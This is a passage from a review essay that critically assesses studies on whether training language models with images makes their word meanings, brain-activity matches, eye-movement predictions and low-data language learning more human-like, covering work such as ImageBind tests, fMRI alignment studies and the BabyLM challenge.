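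They also compared the models' embeddings. For each of 349 groups of three words, such as "small", "little" and "big", they checked whether the first word was closer to its synonym than to its antonym, which would happen half the time by chance. In four of five model pairs, visual training changed the score by less than one point. In the fifth, VisualBERT scored 8 points below BERT. CLIP scored highest on the visual words, at 75%, though its training text and objective could account for that.

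This is a poor test of whether a model knows what things look like. "Sugarless" was often closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", apparently because the words are spelled similarly. Common words also tended to be close to other common words, whatever they meant. These problems affect text-only and vision-language models alike, and could easily hide a small effect of visual training.

### What a sentence implies but doesn't mention

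When people read "He hammered the nail into the wall", they can tell that the nail is horizontal, though the sentence doesn't say so. In a common experiment, people read such a sentence, then look at a picture of a nail and confirm that the sentence mentioned one. They respond faster if the nail in the picture points the way the sentence implies. Many psychologists take this as evidence that readers simulate what they read about.

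Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, gave the materials from five such experiments to ImageBind, a multimodal model that represents text, images and sounds in one space. They measured whether ImageBind's vector for a sentence was closer to the picture or sound that matched it than to one that didn't. It was closer for implied shape, such as whether an eagle's wings are spread or folded, and for implied colour, such as that of coffee with or without milk. These differences were very small, about 0.01 in cosine similarity. They found no difference for an object's orientation, its apparent size or the loudness of a sound.

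Jones and colleagues ran a text-only version to find out whether this sensitivity came from learning with images. They compared each sentence with an explicit description, such as "the nail was horizontal". ImageBind's vectors matched the right description more closely for shape, but not reliably for any other property. Vectors from GPT-2, a text-only model of roughly similar size, showed no such difference for any property, and a follow-up with BERT gave much the same result.

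When Jones and colleagues compared ImageBind and GPT-2 directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.203). The fact that only one of the models passed the threshold for significance therefore does not show that learning from images made a difference. The models also differ in more than whether they learned from images. ImageBind was trained to produce a single vector for a whole sentence, while the researchers had to average GPT-2's vectors to get one.

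The results for orientation are more informative about how vision and language combine. ImageBind could match "the nail was horizontal" to a picture of a horizontal nail, so it could recognise orientation. But it failed to connect hammering a nail into a wall with the nail being horizontal. Better vision wouldn't fix that, because the model lost the information when it processed the sentence.

Jones and colleagues also used the models to predict how quickly people had responded in the original experiments. People took about 47 milliseconds longer when the picture didn't fit the sentence. ImageBind's similarity scores helped predict response times for shape, but GPT-2's did not help overall. After the researchers accounted for ImageBind's scores, people were still slower when the picture didn't fit, so the model captured only part of how people respond.

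The way a model combines words and pictures made some difference. ViLT, which processes both in a single network, predicted response times for shape better than CLIP, despite training on a hundredth as many captioned images. But BridgeTower, which also mixes the two inputs, did worse than CLIP, so the results do not clearly support the view that human-like meaning needs close integration of the senses.

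### Rating a word and thinking about it

Most of these tests ask a model directly about a property. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found that models can look much less human-like when they aren't told which property to consider. They asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", someone might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe, or of a related idea such as creativity.

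The researchers sorted the answers into four types: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and associations with other words. For each word, they calculated how often each type came up and compared the results with those from people who did the same task. No model's correlation with people was higher than 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. With another set of 236 abstract words, the best models reached 0.33 and people 0.91. Emotions and inner states came up much less often in the models' answers than in people's, and associations with other words came up much more often. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and models from different companies were more like each other than like people.

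The same models did far better at rating words on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion and social life. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. The models evidently encode much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do. A high score for predicting people's ratings, as in the study by Xu and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the same properties as people when it uses a word.

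The figure of 0.37 may exaggerate the difference, because the ceiling comes from comparing groups of people. The researchers ran each model ten times, which may be more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. One person would match a group's average less well than another group does. The people in the first experiment also answered in German, while the models worked with English translations. Neither problem obviously explains why models from different companies would lean towards word associations in the same way.

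The models Chlapanis and colleagues tested include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which all take images, so visual training hasn't closed the gap between models and people. The study didn't compare text-only models with vision-language models, so its results can't show whether visual training narrows the gap. It is also unclear whether more pictures would help with abstract words. The models mentioned properties that involve the senses and movement at a rate fairly close to people's, though often for different words. They fell furthest short on emotions and inner states, and a photograph can show only the outward signs of these.

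## Testing models against brain activity, eye movements and word prediction

Recordings of brain activity and eye movements show how people respond to words without asking them about a particular property, so they can test something that ratings can't. But scores for how well models match these recordings are easy to misread, and studies that used them to compare text-only and vision-language models have reached opposite results.

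### From a model's numbers to a brain scan

Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity by several seconds. A scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, or voxels. To predict a scan, researchers take the vector that one layer of a model produces for each sentence people read. For each voxel, a regression weights the numbers in the vector so that their sum comes as close as possible to the recorded activity. A vector from GPT2-XL, a text-only model that several of these studies use, has 1,600 numbers, but an experiment may have only a few hundred sentences. With more weights than sentences, a regression could fit almost any recorded activity, so researchers add a penalty that keeps the weights small.

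A common score compares the model's errors on sentences left out of the fitting with the errors from always predicting the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of predicting the average)

If predicting the average gives a squared error of 4.0 and the model gives 3.8, R² is 0.05, meaning the model explains 5% of the variation. Other studies report the correlation between predicted and recorded activity.

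In an influential comparison of 43 models, GPT2-XL explained all the variation in one set of brain recordings, apart from noise. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also work by predicting the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found much simpler explanations for most of the match.

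The original team had picked its test sentences at random, so a test sentence often came from the same short passage as sentences used to fit the weights. Brain activity drifts slowly, so scans from one passage resemble each other regardless of what the sentences mean. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used no information about language, only which passage each scan came from and how close together the scans were. It beat GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in another. Keeping whole passages out of the fitting and using them only for testing removes this problem. *Illusions of Alignment*, a later and broader check of models, methods and recordings, also identifies random splitting as a weakness.

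Even with whole passages held back for testing, an untrained GPT2-XL predicted brain activity, but only as well as sentence length and position in the passage did. Most of the trained model's score came from those two features and from static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. Word senses and sentence structure added a little. These results come mainly from one set of recordings with few readers. Because static vectors carry information about what words mean, a brain score could still reflect a change in a model's word meanings, even if it shows little about how the model processes sentences.

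Some findings suggest a resemblance between language models and the brain that length and position alone would not obviously produce. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* reports that successive layers of GPT2-XL and Llama 2 correspond to successive moments of electrical activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match between models and brain activity held under a different measure of similarity, and that it appeared only for models trained on human language.

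Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, is far more sceptical. Jia tested whether a model's values predicted brain activity better than several decoys, such as random numbers or the model's own values shifted in time. No model passed both this test and three others. The method could detect simpler signals, such as the brain's response to the start of a word, but the correlation between predicted and recorded activity was above zero in only 35 of 414 comparisons, even before the decoys were considered. Other teams have clearly predicted brain activity in similar recordings, so the failure may have more to do with the processed data Jia used than with language models.

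Even a reliable match between a model and human data doesn't show that the two share a mechanism. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, generated artificial answers from each of 20 vision models, then fitted all 20 to those answers. The best-fitting model was not always the one that produced them. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that vision models that match a brain area equally well can differ sharply in how they relate to the other areas. The paper distinguishes models that are useful for prediction from models of how the brain works, which must meet a higher standard.

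Comparing a text-only model with the vision-language model built from it avoids some of these problems, since both receive the same information about sentence length and position. Their language parts are also the same size. This matters because larger models predict brain activity better, up to about 7 billion parameters according to *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*. But if most of the score comes from features the two models share, even a real difference in how they represent meaning will change the score only slightly.

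### Concept words in sentences and with pictures

*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots et al., 2026) compared six vision-language models and four text-only models with brain recordings from 16 people. The participants thought about the meaning of 180 words, ranging from "bird" and "dance" to "argumentatively". They read each word in six sentences in one condition and saw it with six pictures in another. The researchers used representational similarity analysis, which requires no fitted weights, and analysed language areas in the left half of the brain separately from areas that process images.

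When people saw pictures, every vision-language model matched their brain activity better than its text-only counterpart. VisualBERT matched it best, with a correlation of 0.48 in the visual areas. This comparison cannot separate the effect of visual training from that of visual input, because the vision-language models received the pictures and the text-only models received only the word.

The sentence condition is the fairer test of visual training. The models received the same sentences that people had read, with no picture. (LXMERT, an early model that can't run without an image, got random noise.) The correlations with brain activity, from each model's best layer, were:

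| Text-only model | Vision-language model | Language areas | Visual areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | VisualBERT | 0.02 → 0.10 | 0.03 → 0.09 |
| BERT | LXMERT | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Idefics2 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | LLaVA-NeXT | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.04 → 0.06 |

VisualBERT and LXMERT did significantly better than BERT in both areas, but neither of the newer models did significantly better than the language model it contains. LXMERT's developers also trained its text component from scratch rather than starting from BERT.

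Even the significant differences deserve some caution. The reported p-values are consistent with a test that treats all 16,110 word pairs as independent observations, though each word appears in 179 of them. Some middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3 had correlations of −0.09 with the language areas. A negative correlation with brain activity is hard to interpret, and if something incidental can move the score that far below zero, it could perhaps move it as far above. VisualBERT's best result in both areas came from its first layer, which does little to combine the words of a sentence. In the language areas, its correlation fell to about zero by the last layers. If visual training helped, it seems to have changed the vectors for individual words and not how the model processes them in context.

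Bavaresco and colleagues ran two further analyses to find out where the matches came from. For the picture condition, they gave the models only the words and compared their responses with the same brain recordings. The match fell sharply for CLIP, a similar model called ALIGN, VisualBERT and LLaVA-NeXT, so much of their earlier match had come from the pictures. It barely changed for LXMERT and Idefics2, and the researchers conclude that these two models had learned more human-like concepts during training. Without pictures, VisualBERT still matched the recordings better than BERT did, despite its large drop, while LLaVA-NeXT did worse than Llama 3 in the visual areas.

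Instruction tuning could also explain the result for Idefics2. The researchers compared an instruction-tuned version of it with the base version of Mistral-7B, which has had no such tuning. LLaVA-NeXT, which they compared with an instruction-tuned Llama 3, showed no similar advantage.

For the sentence condition, they used regression to remove from each vision-language model whatever its text-only counterpart could predict. If y is the distance between two words in the vision-language model and x is the distance in the text-only model, the remainder is

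r = y − (a + bx)

They then correlated these remainders with the brain distances. The match dropped in both sets of areas for Idefics2 and in the visual areas for LLaVA-NeXT, so part of these models' resemblance to the brain was already present in the text-only models. The match did not drop significantly for VisualBERT or LXMERT, which the researchers attribute to knowledge gained from multimodal training. But BERT's own correlation with the brain was only 0.02 or 0.03, so removing BERT's contribution could hardly have lowered the scores, whatever VisualBERT and LXMERT had learned.

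### Single nouns, and the opposite result

Two members of the same team, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), had earlier found an advantage for text-only models in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*. They used brain recordings from 36 people who read 320 nouns, half for objects and half for events, one at a time and rated how often they came across each thing in daily life. They placed each noun in neutral sentences such as "Someone mentioned the ticket" before giving it to the models, and compared the models with activity in a network of brain areas involved in meaning.

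BERT's correlation with brain activity was 0.23, while VisualBERT's was about 0.12. SimCSE, a version of BERT trained further on a million sentences from Wikipedia, also matched brain activity better than MCSE, which had the same training plus 83,000 captioned photographs. Once the researchers removed what BERT and SimCSE could predict, VisualBERT and MCSE no longer correlated with brain activity. The researchers suggest that captions may have shifted the models' word meanings towards the concrete.

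The text-only models also matched human ratings of the same nouns more closely on 48 aspects of experience, such as colour, hand action and unpleasantness. Adding photographs lowered the correlation with these ratings from 0.52 for SimCSE to 0.45 for MCSE.

Bavaresco and Fernández also tested the models on caption-like sentences, such as "There is a pizza on a table in a restaurant". The vision-language models had learned from captions, so the neutral sentences may have put them at a disadvantage. All the models improved, but the text-only models stayed ahead. The kind of noun made more difference. The text-only models' advantage came mostly from nouns for events, which are harder to recognise in a photograph. For objects, BERT and VisualBERT no longer differed significantly, though SimCSE kept a small lead over MCSE. This fits the idea that visual training helps more with visible things,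 but even for objects the vision-language models did not do better than the text-only ones.

The two studies can both be right because the people in them were doing different things. People may well picture a bird when they read "bird" in a sentence about a cage and have to think about the word's meaning, but they may not when they see the word alone and judge how often they come across birds. Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that single nouns did not call up enough visual knowledge to appear in the recordings. If so, vision-language models would have an advantage only when the brain activity reflects what things look like.

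The scores only partly fit this explanation. VisualBERT's correlation with brain activity was about the same in the two studies, at 0.10 and 0.12. BERT's was 0.23 for single nouns and 0.02 in the other study, which accounts for nearly all of the reversal. The studies differ in brain areas and amount of noise, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if single nouns had failed to evoke images, we might expect VisualBERT to do worse with them, yet the main change was in BERT's score. The choice of nouns could be one reason. They came from eight categories, including food, tools and social events, and a model can score well just by telling those categories apart. The 180 words in the later study had no such structure. To settle the matter, researchers would have to scan the same people reading the same words with and without context.

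The studies disagree less about newer models than their titles suggest. The 2025 study tested no newer models, and in the 2026 study Idefics2 and LLaVA-NeXT did no better than their own language models when they received only sentences. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) is consistent with these results. It looked for brain areas that respond consistently to a concept in both words and pictures, and found that all 15 models it tested, text-only and multimodal, matched activity there. Some of these areas respond only weakly to language, so a text-only model can evidently capture part of what the brain represents about a concept beyond the word itself.

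### The same sentences for readers and matched pairs

The reading study by Wu and colleagues is the closest test so far of whether visual training makes a modern model more like a human reader. Fifty-two native English speakers read 148 sentences from five science and technology articles, one sentence at a time, while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Fifty-one of them provided usable eye data and 50 provided usable scans. The study compared three text-only models with visually trained counterparts (Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-VL-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B with DeepSeek-VL-7B, and Mistral-7B with Idefics2) and gave all six only the text.

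Readers' eyes often jump back to an earlier word, for example to resolve an ambiguity or to connect a new word with what came before. A transformer does something loosely comparable. As it processes a word, it draws on each earlier word to a different degree, and these degrees are called attention weights. Each layer of the models has 28 to 32 sets of weights, called heads. The 148 sentences contain 7,421 pairs of a later word l and an earlier word m. For each pair, the researchers predicted how often a reader's eyes would jump back from l to m:

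jumps(l, m) ≈ b₁A₁(l, m) + b₂A₂(l, m) + … + b_H A_H(l, m)

Here A₁ to A_H are the attention weights from the H heads of a layer, and the regression finds the values of b. The researchers fitted these values on four articles and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until each article had been the test article. They chose the layer using only the four articles, so a layer that matched the test article by chance could not raise a model's score.

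The same attention weights served to predict brain activity. For each backward jump, the researchers took the scan 5 seconds later, when the blood-oxygen response should be near its peak. Their main results were:

| Pair | Advantage for the vision-language model on eye movements | Difference in whole-cortex match (95% confidence interval) | Least visual fifth of sentences | Most visual fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
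| Qwen2 | Yes (p = 0.0072) | −0.0006 (−0.0033 to 0.0022) | −0.0014 | +0.0030 |
| DeepSeek | Yes (p = 0.0020) | +0.0005 (−0.0021 to 0.0031) | −0.0025 | +0.0022 |
| Mistral/Idefics2 | Not significant (p = 0.1711) | +0.0014 (−0.0011 to 0.0038) | +0.0015 | +0.0014 |

The last three columns show the vision-language model's correlation with brain activity minus the text-only model's. The correlations are on a transformed scale, which barely changes them when they are small.

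The advantage on eye movements is reliable but tiny. When the researchers repeated the test using the models' word vectors instead of attention weights, the advantage was 0.0016 for Qwen2-VL and 0.0033 for DeepSeek-VL, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. For a smaller pair, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-VL-2B, it was similar, at 0.0015.

It isn't obvious why training on photographs would help a model predict where readers look back. Ambiguity and links between distant words can make readers look back, and both are features of language, so the vision-language models' additional training text seems at least as likely as the pictures to have caused the gain. A larger gain for sentences about visible things would point towards the pictures, but the researchers tested for that pattern only in the brain data.

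Idefics2 showed no significant gain over Mistral-7B, but the data don't establish that it gained less than Qwen2-VL. With word vectors, its estimated advantage was 0.0010, with a confidence interval from −0.0009 to 0.0029, which includes both zero and Qwen2-VL's gain. A smaller gain would still be unsurprising, since LoRA had left Idefics2's language model nearly unchanged.

Across the whole cortex, all three pairs passed the equivalence test, so any average difference was too small to matter by the researchers' standard. Bayes factors showed that the data were about 6 times as likely under no difference as under a difference for Qwen2, and 3.6 times as likely for Mistral and Idefics2. This evidence covers only brain activity in the moments after backward jumps during reading.

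To look for differences that the whole-cortex average might hide, Wu and colleagues gave 143 of the sentences a score for visual strength. This was the average of people's ratings of how much they experience each noun, verb or other content word through sight. For each reader, the researchers then fitted

D = α + βV + γL

where D is the vision-language model's advantage on a sentence, V is the sentence's visual strength and L is a measure of its length. If β is positive, the vision-language model does relatively better on more visual sentences.

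The average slope was positive for Qwen2 (0.0017) and DeepSeek (0.0025), but slightly negative and not significant for the Mistral and Idefics2 pair. When the researchers compared the pairs directly, the Qwen2 and DeepSeek slopes were both significantly larger than the Idefics2 slope. As the table shows, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL matched the brain a little less well than their text-only relatives on the least visual sentences and a little better on the most visual ones. Visual training may have made these two models more brain-like for visible things and slightly less so for other things, but it did not make them more brain-like in general.

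We would expect this pattern if sight grounds the meaning of words, and it is the best evidence for that view in research on reading. But visual strength explained only 2.0% of the variance between sentences for Qwen2 and 2.8% for DeepSeek, or correlations of roughly 0.14 and 0.17. The slope was positive for 32 of 50 readers with Qwen2 and 34 of 50 with DeepSeek, and it was too small to be significant in the smaller Qwen pair.

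The number of sentences is a more serious limit than the number of readers. All 50 people read the same sentences, and the significance tests show whether the slope would probably hold for other readers, but not whether it would hold for other sentences. With only 143 sentences from five articles, a few unusual ones could produce a correlation of 0.14. The measure of visual strength is also crude. It averages over words and ignores how they combine, so "The telescope saw no light" would count as highly visual. Even if the slope is real, the captions could have produced it without the pictures.

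### When people and models see the scene

People often hear language while looking at what it describes. Experiments on this situation mostly measure the effect of visual input. Models that also see have a much larger advantage in these experiments than in those where models receive only text.

In *Multi-modal brain encoding models for multi-modal stimuli* (2025), multimodal models predicted the brain activity of people watching films better than models that took only video or only sound. The video and sound features supplied to the models accounted for only part of the advantage. The rest must have come from how the models combined the inputs or from what they learned about one input from another. *Uncovering Brain-Like Hierarchical Patterns in Vision-Language Models through fMRI-Based Neural Encoding* (2025) also reports better predictions from vision-language models than from models with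 a single kind of input. CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text, tended to match brain areas specialised for vision or for language. METER, which merges visual and language information, more closely matched areas that combine information from several senses. This is some evidence, though from very few models, that a model's design affects whether it integrates information as the brain does.

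In *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction*, Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how people and models use a scene to anticipate a word. They cut 100 six-second clips from the films *The Prestige* and *The Usual Suspects*, each ending just before a chosen word. Participants saw the word first, then the clip, and rated from 0 to 100 how relevant the clip was for predicting the word. Of the 600 participants, 200 watched the clips with sound, 200 watched them without sound and 200 only heard them.

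The models received either the dialogue alone or the dialogue with the video. For FLAVA, a small model trained on images and text, and for LLaMA-7B with an added vision component, the researchers calculated the probability of the target word among all the words in the film. They gave GPT-4 much the same instructions as the participants. The correlations with people's average ratings were as follows, with the text-only figures worked out from the ratios that the paper reports:

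| Model | Dialogue only | Dialogue and video | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Kewenig and colleagues give the average gain as about 0.18, although these three figures average 0.15. Either way, the gain is large and comes from visual input. FLAVA had already trained on images before it was tested with and without the video, so the comparison can't show whether that training made its handling of words more human-like.

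Two features of the design may have made the gain larger. First, the researchers used CLIP and BERT to choose the clips, half from those where the picture seemed most relevant to the word and half from those where it seemed least relevant. Everyday scenes are probably less clear-cut. Second, they compared dialogue-only models with people who had only heard the clips, and models given video with people who had watched them. This matches the inputs fairly, but the human ratings changed along with the models' answers, so part of the gain could come from viewers' ratings being easier to predict than listeners'.

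FLAVA's correlation of 0.42, against a human ceiling of 0.58, implies that it captured 52% of the variance that a model could explain. The paper reports 72%, which is the ratio of the two correlations, but shares of variance depend on squared correlations. The paper's figures for eye movements do fit squared ratios.

Even 52% is too high, because the two correlations have different maximums. The ceiling of 0.58 is the correlation between one participant's ratings and the average of the other 199. The researchers scored FLAVA against an average over participants, in which most individual differences cancel out. If those differences are independent, a perfect model could reach about 0.99 against an average of 200 people. FLAVA therefore did somewhat worse than a typical participant at predicting the group's view, and explained about 18% of the variation in average ratings between clips. When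 the researchers predicted individual ratings of clips they had held back, FLAVA explained 7.6% of the variation and GPT-4 explained 6.1%. Without the video, none of the models did better than guessing the average.

Kewenig and colleagues argue that learning from words and images together matters more than size, because FLAVA did at least as well as the far larger GPT-4. But with only 100 clips, a difference between 0.42 and 0.40 could easily be chance, and the three models differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of joint training. The evidence that attention matters is stronger. Replacing CLIP's learned attention weights with equal or shuffled ones reversed the relationship between the model's confidence and people's ratings.

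The researchers also used webcams to track where people looked. They compared this with the parts of the picture that received most attention in BLIP, a vision-language model in which the text can direct attention to the image. The correlation was 0.27, close to the 0.32 between viewers. It was only 0.14 for BLIP's vision encoder without the text, but the human data for that comparison came from silent clips, for which the correlation between viewers was also lower, at 0.21.

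## Testing whether pictures help a model learn language from little text

Children learn a language from at most about 100 million words, while LLaMA3-70B was trained on roughly 150,000 times as much text. Children also see the world while they hear people talk about it, so sight might explain part of the difference. If it does, a model that learns from pictures as well as text should need fewer words than a text-only model to learn a language equally well. Researchers test this by training small models from scratch on about as many words as a child hears, some with pictures and some without. They use this little text because a model trained on trillions of words may have little left to learn from pictures.

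*Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (Amariucai and Warstadt, 2024) describes one way sight could help, called cross-situational learning. A child who hears "ball" while looking at a ball and a dog can't tell which one the word means. If the child later hears it while looking at a ball and a cup, only the ball fits both times. Sight might also help with grammar. *Loop Before You Leap* (Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's proposal that learners use clues from meaning to work out which words are nouns and which are verbs.

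There are also reasons to doubt that pictures would help. People blind from birth learn rich meanings even for visual words, so sight can't be essential to learning them. Children may also need fewer words than models do because the brain learns differently from a neural network, in which case pictures would not close the gap.

### The BabyLM challenge and its grammar test

Much of this research comes from BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Teams train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the organisers want to find out why models need so much text and to build better models of human learning. A model may go through its text several times, but since 2025 the organisers have set a limit of ten passes.

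The competition's main grammar test is BLiMP (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each pair contrasts a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time. The test requires no instructions, so it suits models too small to follow them.

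In 2024 the organisers added a track for models that learn from images. They supplied a set of 100 million words, half ordinary text and half captions, with 2.9 million images. The word limit was the same as for text-only models, so a team that used this set gave up half of the ordinary text. Speech to children, for example, fell from 29 million words to about 15 million. The pictures could raise scores only if their benefit outweighed that loss.

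### Few entries and no clear benefit

Amariucai and Warstadt had already tried adding images for the first challenge. Earlier vision-language models often did worse on language tests than the text-only models they came from, and Amariucai and Warstadt suspected that captions were to blame. Captions are short and formulaic, and a model that trains on them last may forget more complex language. They therefore trained FLAVA, a model with separate encoders for text and images, from scratch on Wikipedia articles and their pictures. They mixed training on text alone, images alone and the two together. These were the BLiMP scores:

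| Words of text | No images | 40,000 images | 400,000 images | 4 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 63.96% | 63.98% | 63.31% | 64.53% |
| 100 million | 71.32% | 70.45% | 71.90% | 70.93% |

Training on ten times as much text raised the score by about 7 points. Adding images raised or lowered it by less than a point. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each combination, so differences this small may be due to chance.

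A more serious problem is that the models never learned to connect the pictures with words. When choosing a photograph's caption from 1,000 options, they were right 0.1% of the time, the same as guessing. The original FLAVA, trained on more data, was right 32% of the time. Amariucai and Warstadt suggest several possible causes, including a faulty training schedule and the loose connection between Wikipedia articles and their pictures. The experiment therefore can't show how much a model would gain from pictures it had learned to interpret.

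*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no team in that year's vision track beat the organisers' two baselines, which were based on existing designs called GIT and Flamingo. The 2025 track drew one entry, which averaged 49.0 on the language tasks, against 54.7 for GIT and 55.8 for Flamingo. Its developers designed it to run on small devices, so its low score is poor evidence about whether vision helps.

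The 2025 challenge also measured how human-like the models were, testing, for example, whether they gave low probability to words that people read slowly, learned words in the same order as children, and inflected made-up words as people do. GIT scored 7.6 and Flamingo 4.1, while GPT-2, a text-only baseline, scored 17.1. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in design and GPT-2 trained on 100 million words of ordinary text. Still, the scores provide no evidence that learning from pictures made the models more human-like.

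Some teams did beat the vision baselines in 2025, in papers for the accompanying workshop. Ganescu and colleagues built a model that adjusts how much it draws on the picture for each word, and their paper received an award from Charpentier and colleagues. Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025), in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, also beat earlier baselines, but their vision-language models did worse than text-only ones on grammar. Taking a weighted average of the parameters of a vision-language model and a text-only model made up part of the difference.

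The organisers dropped the separate vision track for 2026 because it had drawn too few entries and none had beaten the baselines (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4*). Teams may still use captioned images in the text tracks. A few unsuccessful entries are weak evidence that pictures can't help, especially as Charpentier and colleagues accept that the track's design may have held models back. The organisers had supplied image vectors computed in advance, and using these may be harder than training the language and vision parts together.

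### Learning words from a few captions

Pictures have helped more with word meanings. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small models from scratch on 64,000 to 32 million words of captions. One kind of model received only the captions, another received the captions with their pictures, and a third received each picture with the words of its caption one at a time. This third kind could learn what tends to be in view when people use a word, but not which words tend to occur together.

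With little data, this third kind of model matched human ratings of how closely two words are related better than the text-only model did. It was also better at predicting features that people list for a word, such as that apples are edible. By the largest dataset, the text-only model had caught up or moved ahead. The text-only model was also better at telling synonyms from antonyms and at identifying parts of speech. Pictures thus helped only with some kinds of word knowledge, and only with datasets that Zhuang and colleagues call small even by the standards of human learning.

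The model trained on both full captions and pictures did no better than the text-only model. In the version based on GIT, the two models' judgments about words were almost the same. The words were evidently easy enough to predict from one another that the model learned little from the images.

The models that learned from pictures and single words were most human-like on concrete words, as expected if sight grounds the meaning of words, while the text-only models showed no such pattern. But the picture-trained models did worse on verbs, probably because a still photograph shows little of an action. They also differed from people on colour words, so learning from images can move a model away from human judgments even on visible properties. Someone may call "red" and "blue" closely related because both are colours, while a model that learns from pictures may separate them because they look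 so different.

In a follow-up, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2024), in *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling*, found a way to combine the two sources. Their model learned to predict the next word and to match words with pictures, using the loss

L = L_text + 0.3 × L_match

The researchers applied the matching only to the model's first layer and let each word draw on no more than the two tokens before it. In that layer, a word's vector contains little about the rest of the sentence, so the picture affects what the model learns about the word itself. At every dataset size, the new model beat a text-only model trained on the same captions at judging relatedness and predicting features. When they mixed captions with ordinary text, the new model also had around 5% lower perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model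 is choosing between, so this is like going from 100 options to 95.

In the same experiments, the new model did better than GIT and Flamingo, the designs behind the BabyLM baselines. Whether pictures help therefore depends partly on how developers connect them to words. The failures in the vision track may reflect the designs that teams and organisers used more than any limit on what models can learn from pictures.

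### Separating the pictures from the captions

Hotta and colleagues asked why training with images lowers grammar scores. They suspected that combining pictures with words takes more processing than a small model can do. To test this, they compared a standard 12-layer transformer with a "looped" one that runs its 12 layers four times, which adds processing but no parameters. Both models represent an image as a single vector placed before the caption.

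The text-only models trained on 100 million words of ordinary text. The vision-language models trained on 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions with images. The researchers also trained controls on this second set of words without the images. These are the average BLiMP scores from three runs of each model:

| Training | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 75.21% | 76.16% |
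| Half text, half captions, with images | 71.37% | 72.31% |
| The same words without images, joined into long blocks | 70.56% | 71.31% |
| The same words without images, grouped as in training with images | – | 70.46% |

Training with images lowered the standard model's score by 3.84 points and the looped model's by 3.86, so the looped model's extra processing did not solve the problem. These two results alone might suggest that learning from pictures harms grammar.

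The control in the last row suggests another explanation for the looped vision-language model's loss of 3.86 points. The control used the same words as that model, in the same order and groups, but had no images. It scored 5.71 points below text-only training (95% confidence interval 2.73 to 8.68), and adding the images raised the score by 1.85 points. The best estimate is therefore that the change in text lowered the score and the images made up for part of the drop.

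The change in text could have done so much harm for several reasons. Captions contain few of the constructions that BLiMP tests. To make room for captions, the researchers kept only the first half of the ordinary text, which removed all the film subtitles and Wikipedia articles. More than half of what remained was speech to children. The researchers also fed in each caption separately, whereas text-only training joins sentences into long blocks. As a result, the standard vision-language model was adjusted about twice as many times as the text-only model for the same number of words. The control doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed. But the controls in the third row used long blocks and also did badly, so feeding in captions separately can't be the whole explanation.

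The effect of training order also suggests that the text matters. The looped model scored 66.62% when training shifted gradually from text to captions, and 72.70% when it shifted from captions to text. This fits Amariucai and Warstadt's suspicion that a model forgets complex language if it trains on captions last.

The benefit from the images is much less certain than the harm from the change in text. Adding images raised the score by 2.23, 0.28 and 3.04 points in the three pairs of runs, an average of 1.85. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average is −1.67 to 5.37, so the data are compatible with a small loss or a large gain. Ten pairs with the same average and spread would have given an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.9, which would rule out zero. Removing the image also removes one position from the sequence, so part of the 1.85 points could come from the extra position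 rather than the picture. The researchers tried to check this with blank images, but those training runs failed.

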